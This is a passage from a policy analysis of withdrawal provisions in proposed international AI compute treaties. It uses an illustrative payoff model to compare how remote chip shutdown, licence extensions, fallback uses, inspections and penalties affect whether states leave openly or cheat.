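| Design | What changes in the example | Cost of notice | Cost of cheating | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown after notice | Nothing | 90 | 80 | Published, as an option in Scher and colleagues |
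| No shutdown during a proper withdrawal | Chance of shutdown after notice falls to 20 percent | 30 | 80 | Inferred |
| The same, with inspections and a freeze on chip movements | Other losses from leaving also rise from 10 to 25 | 45 | 80 | Inferred, from published parts |
| Any one of three other states can extend licences | Chance of shutdown after notice falls to 51 percent | 61 | 60 to 80 | Published for another purpose |
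| Chips fall back to permitted uses | A shutdown costs 40 instead of 100 | 42 | 56 | Published for another purpose |
| Verification without remote shutdown | No shutdown, so no need for a purge | 10 | 20 | Published |
| Better detection | Chance of detection rises to 60 percent | 90 | 110 | Published |

### Protecting a state that gives notice

Members could promise to keep renewing the licences of any state that gives proper notice, and to withhold them only from a state caught cheating. If a state believed that this promise cut the chance of shutdown to 20 percent, leaving openly would always be better for it than cheating. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would instead let a regulator or treaty body refuse renewals because of current risk levels or an operator's legal status, as well as for breaking safety rules. Notice of withdrawal could arguably affect both risk and legal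 status, so a treaty that protected departing states would have to exclude those grounds explicitly.

The drawback is that this protection makes leaving easy. Every state that values its freedom at more than 30 now leaves, whereas under the full shutdown power every state that valued it at less than 80 stayed and complied. Cheating stops, but the treaty may have few members left.

Weaker protection would avoid most of this loss. At a 65 percent chance of shutdown, a state loses 75 by giving notice and 80 by cheating, so nearly all the states that stayed before would still stay, and the rest would leave openly. Kaplow and Shavell's authority similarly sets the fine for reporting a leak at or just below the expected fine for hiding one. A treaty could get the same result without relying on chance by shutting down 65 percent of a departing state's chips and leaving the others running.

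However, this narrow margin depends on numbers that nobody knows. A state that puts its chance of being caught at 30 percent expects to lose 65 by cheating, and will cheat. Protection must also be stronger if freedom is worthless to a state without chips. In that case, the chance of shutdown must be no higher than the 40 percent chance of detection for notice to be the better choice for every state that wants to leave. A state then leaves the treaty's limits behind when it values freedom at 83, down from 133.

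The promise might also expire too soon, because it would normally end when the withdrawal took effect. But even temporary protection helps. If the chips' value is spread evenly over four years and a 12-month notice period protects the first year's share, the state risks losing 75 instead of 100, and giving notice costs 70.

### Making the promise believable

A rival that would gain from disabling a withdrawing state's chips has a reason to break any promise to leave them running, and it might be able to do so quickly. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each AI chip. Each block performs an essential part of the chip's work and stops when its licensed usage runs out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, long enough to restore a broken communication link. With licences that short, a state could lose the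 use of its chips within a week or so of giving notice, regardless of the treaty's terms.

Petrie wants to prevent attackers from using the security blocks to stop legitimate work. But a refusal by the licence's proper issuer is not an attack, and Petrie leaves who should authorise chips out of the paper's scope.

The approving states could make their promise harder to break by signing a year's licences in advance and leaving them with a neutral country, which would release them if a member gave notice of withdrawal. This is an extrapolation from Petrie's work, and it would not fit the main design, in which each block generates a random number that its next licence must match, so nobody can sign the licence early. In one variant, the block instead uses its identity number and a counter, which the approvers could predict, so they could sign licences ahead of time.

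But the stored licences would also protect a cheating country that stole them, and the neutral country would need to resist bribes and threats from both sides.

### Inspections and a freeze from the day of notice

A state that is already cheating could also give notice to gain protection, much as North Korea gave notice in 1993 when it was close to being caught. Suppose half of the cheating states that would otherwise be caught give notice first, and then lose only what an honest leaver loses. With a 65 percent chance of shutdown after notice, the expected loss from cheating falls from 80 to 65. That is less than the expected loss of 75 from honest notice, so states go back to cheating.

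Protection should therefore depend on what inspectors find. From the day it gave notice, the departing state would open its declared data centres and any suspected sites to inspectors and leave its chips where they were. The protection would end if inspectors found a hidden site or discovered that chips had gone missing earlier. The freeze would also have to cover purchases of uncontrolled chips. Otherwise the state could use the protected months to collect what it needed to break the limits on the day it left.

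Published proposals already contain parts of this package. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors also supervise withdrawal, but the chips end up abroad or destroyed, whereas a freeze would leave them in place and running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a state caught cheating could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections. A state that withdraws openly could make the same offer.

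The state could also unplug the chips it had used for AI development and let inspectors confirm this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that cutting power to a whole data centre would stop any other important computing there, so it advises keeping that computing separate from AI development.

Inspections have the drawback of showing rivals where a state's computing is located. Iran has cited the threat of attack as a reason for keeping inspectors out. A state that left the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues could still face military strikes. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency it needs can itself endanger a state.

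If inspections add 15 to the cost of notice, a state with strong protection would still withdraw openly, because notice would cost it only 45. With weak protection and a 65 percent chance of shutdown, notice would cost 90 again and the state would cheat. A treaty that demands more openness from departing states therefore has to offer them more protection.

### Letting one state extend licences

Aarne and Petrie propose letting a single approving state, or a majority of them, extend the chips' current rules. They meant this to stop any one approver from holding out for concessions, but it could also protect a departing state.

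Suppose three other states could sign an extension for a departing member, and each has a 20 percent chance of doing so independently. If one signature is enough, there is a 51 percent chance that all three refuse, and the departing state's loss from giving notice is 61. If all three must sign, the chance that at least one refuses is above 99 percent, and the loss is 109. Real governments would not decide independently, but the gap shows how much the signing rule matters. A departing state that was also an approver could sign its own extension, and remote shutdown would hardly threaten it.

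A friendly government might also help a state caught cheating. If the three states were as willing to sign for that state as for one that gave notice, a state would lose about 60 by cheating, slightly less than by giving notice. It would lose the full 80 only if they refused to help a violator.

But an extension also keeps the old rules in force. If the chips themselves enforce the treaty's limits, a departing state's chips would keep working but would still block forbidden training runs. The state would lose less by giving notice because it would keep the computing it was allowed before, but it would need uncontrolled chips for anything more.

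Aarne and Petrie worry that, after every approver has signed stricter rules, one approver could secretly extend the old rules for some of its own data centres, where the chips would be unable to detect that newer rules existed. This would be covert cheating through the feature meant to make the system fairer. They discuss several remedies.

- More approvers could have to sign an extension. But if there are only three blocs, a majority is two, and those two could together make demands of the third.
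- Chips could report which version of the rules they are running and refuse to go back to an older one. A state could still claim that some chips were lost in transit and could not report.
- Each approver's signing key could sit inside a secure processor that numbers or dates every signature and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. The details need further research.

### Falling back to permitted uses

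A chip whose licence expires could keep running small or known-safe computations under a baseline ruleset instead of stopping. Aarne and Petrie compare these permitted uses to a bill of rights, because the approvers could not take them away.

If a fallback to permitted uses preserves 60 percent of the chips' value, a shutdown costs the state 40. Giving notice then costs 42, and cheating costs 56. The cost of cheating also falls because a state that is caught keeps the same permitted uses. In this example, giving notice becomes cheaper than cheating once the fallback preserves more than a quarter of the chips' value, so a modest fallback would be enough.

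Aarne and Petrie think a baseline ruleset would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology. They also doubt that major states would accept being confined to it indefinitely, since it would exclude research on the most advanced AI. They raise the possibility of giving approvers a veto over research chips, while chips that run existing services fall back to the baseline. A departing state could then keep its hospitals and banks running, but it would have to reveal which chips did which work, and the hardware would have to prevent it from moving chips from one use to the other.

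### Verification without a remote off-switch

Without remote shutdown, states in the example that want to leave the treaty do so openly, but little discourages them from leaving. The main deterrent is that the other states will resume their own AI development as soon as they receive notice of withdrawal or detect cheating.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announces Plan A, the group's recommendation for delaying superintelligence until 2040. In Gan's summary of the plan, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and pause development of leading AI systems from 2035 to 2040. Each side declares its computing, inspectors count chips, and training runs take place only in audited data centres.

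Gan's model estimates how much monitoring a pause like this might need. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 from continued cooperation, 3.2 from a successful secret advance, and 1 from an open race, which follows if its cheating is caught in time. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because cheating then also yields about 2.5 on average. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. If a single success could be catastrophic, the parties would need far more monitoring.

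In the model, the longest workable pause also depends on how quickly states can respond. In the main example, a one-month delay in resuming development cuts the pause from 18.9 months to 14.8, and a two-month delay cuts it to 10.9. Gan does not apply this to chips that enforce the rules themselves, but states would have to unlock such chips before they could respond. On these figures, each month spent unlocking them would shorten the workable pause by about four months. That supports Aarne and Petrie's preference for verification, although the model's inputs are illustrative.

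Plan A's pause lasts five years, much longer than any of these periods. Gan finds that the workable period rises to 25.5 months if both countries commit to matching amounts of safety research and can verify it, because cooperation is then worth more to them. Cheaper monitoring also lengthens the period, but in the main example neither change lengthens it nearly enough for a five-year pause.

NIPP (2026), an American security-policy think tank, rejects the premise of these treaty designs. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons that states can count and cap, and that countries compete over inputs such as computing, chip factories and talent. It adds that China gains by slowing others down while it tries to speed up, which would make it likely to cheat. The objection has force for talent and algorithms, which inspectors cannot count, but less for computing,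 which they can.

### Better detection and heavier penalties

Better detection makes states expect to lose more by cheating, without making it easier to leave. With a 60 percent chance of detection, a state would expect to lose as much by cheating as by giving notice of withdrawal, even if shutdown after notice were certain, so the treaty would not need to protect departing states.

The draft by Scher and colleagues contains several measures of this kind. It allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval. American and Chinese auditors could work inside high-risk organisations, and officials could monitor where former AI researchers are employed. Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers, but acknowledge that this might look like paying citizens to betray their country.

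Governments could start on some of this work before any treaty exists. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for them.

These measures are much better at finding hidden data centres than at finding a small team looking for a software flaw in the chips. If states expect to bypass the controls instead of purging the chips, many more inspections may raise their chance of being caught only slightly. Monitoring can also cost too much. At twice the cost assumed in Gan's main example, the two countries would never enter the agreement.

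The parties could instead increase the penalty for cheating. If the chance of detection is 40 percent, cheating is worse for a state than giving notice of withdrawal once the extra penalty exceeds 75, compared with 50 in the original example. Inspectors would not have to detect more cheating, but the state would have to believe that its rivals would impose the penalty.

### The case for keeping exit difficult

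Scher and colleagues would object to making withdrawal easy. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction, whichever country builds it, and that one withdrawal could lead to others. On this view, a state that withdraws openly and then races to build superintelligence is hardly safer than one that cheats, so a treaty that makes withdrawal easy may defeat its own purpose. Their draft is meant to make clear that a state that withdraws gives up its right to AI infrastructure. It also states the threat of force openly, because they expect a clear threat to deter better than an implied one.

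The worked example supports part of this argument. It has 100 states, which value freedom at levels spread evenly from 0 to 100. With the full shutdown power, 20 states cheat and none leave openly. If protection cuts the chance of shutdown to 20 percent, 70 leave openly and none cheat. Protection then reduces total harm only if a state that cheats does, on average, more than 3.5 times as much harm as one that leaves openly. Since 40 percent of cheating states are caught before they finish, each successful one would have to do nearly six times as much harm as a state that leaves openly, assuming that those caught do none.

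Weaker protection is much easier to justify. At a 65 percent chance of shutdown, 25 states leave openly, and the protection is worthwhile if a cheat does on average at least 1.25 times as much harm as an open departure. That threshold would double if every open departure led one more state to leave.

How much worse cheating is for the other states than open withdrawal depends on what they can do with a warning. A warning is worth little if they can only join the race sooner, but it may be worth a great deal if they can persuade the departing state to stay or stop it by force. The draft by Scher and colleagues assumes that the other states can use force, so there is strong reason to want notice under its plan. Yet a state that gave notice and obeyed the draft's exit terms would be certain to lose its chips, which raises the cost of notice in the example to 110, without counting any military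 strikes.

They would respond by raising the expected loss from cheating even further. With notice at 110, this requires either a chance of detection above 60 percent or, if detection stays at 40 percent, an extra penalty above 125. The threat of air strikes might be a large enough penalty for a weak state. That threat is less believable against the United States or China, whose departure would do the most damage.

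Finke worries that states with too little sovereignty will break the agreement, which is a reason to make exit easier. But Finke would still leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could catch up, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputed exits from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. Even without the clause, the Vienna Convention would let a state withdraw after certain fundamental and unforeseen changes of circumstances. Finke thinks the sudden rise of an outside competitor might qualify.

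Extended licences and fallback uses offer a partial compromise, because they would let a departing state keep using its chips, but only for purposes the treaty allowed. That should satisfy a government that wants to leave over inspections or the treaty's costs. A government that wants to leave to build superintelligence would still need uncontrolled chips or a way to bypass the controls, and giving notice would alert its rivals to look for them.
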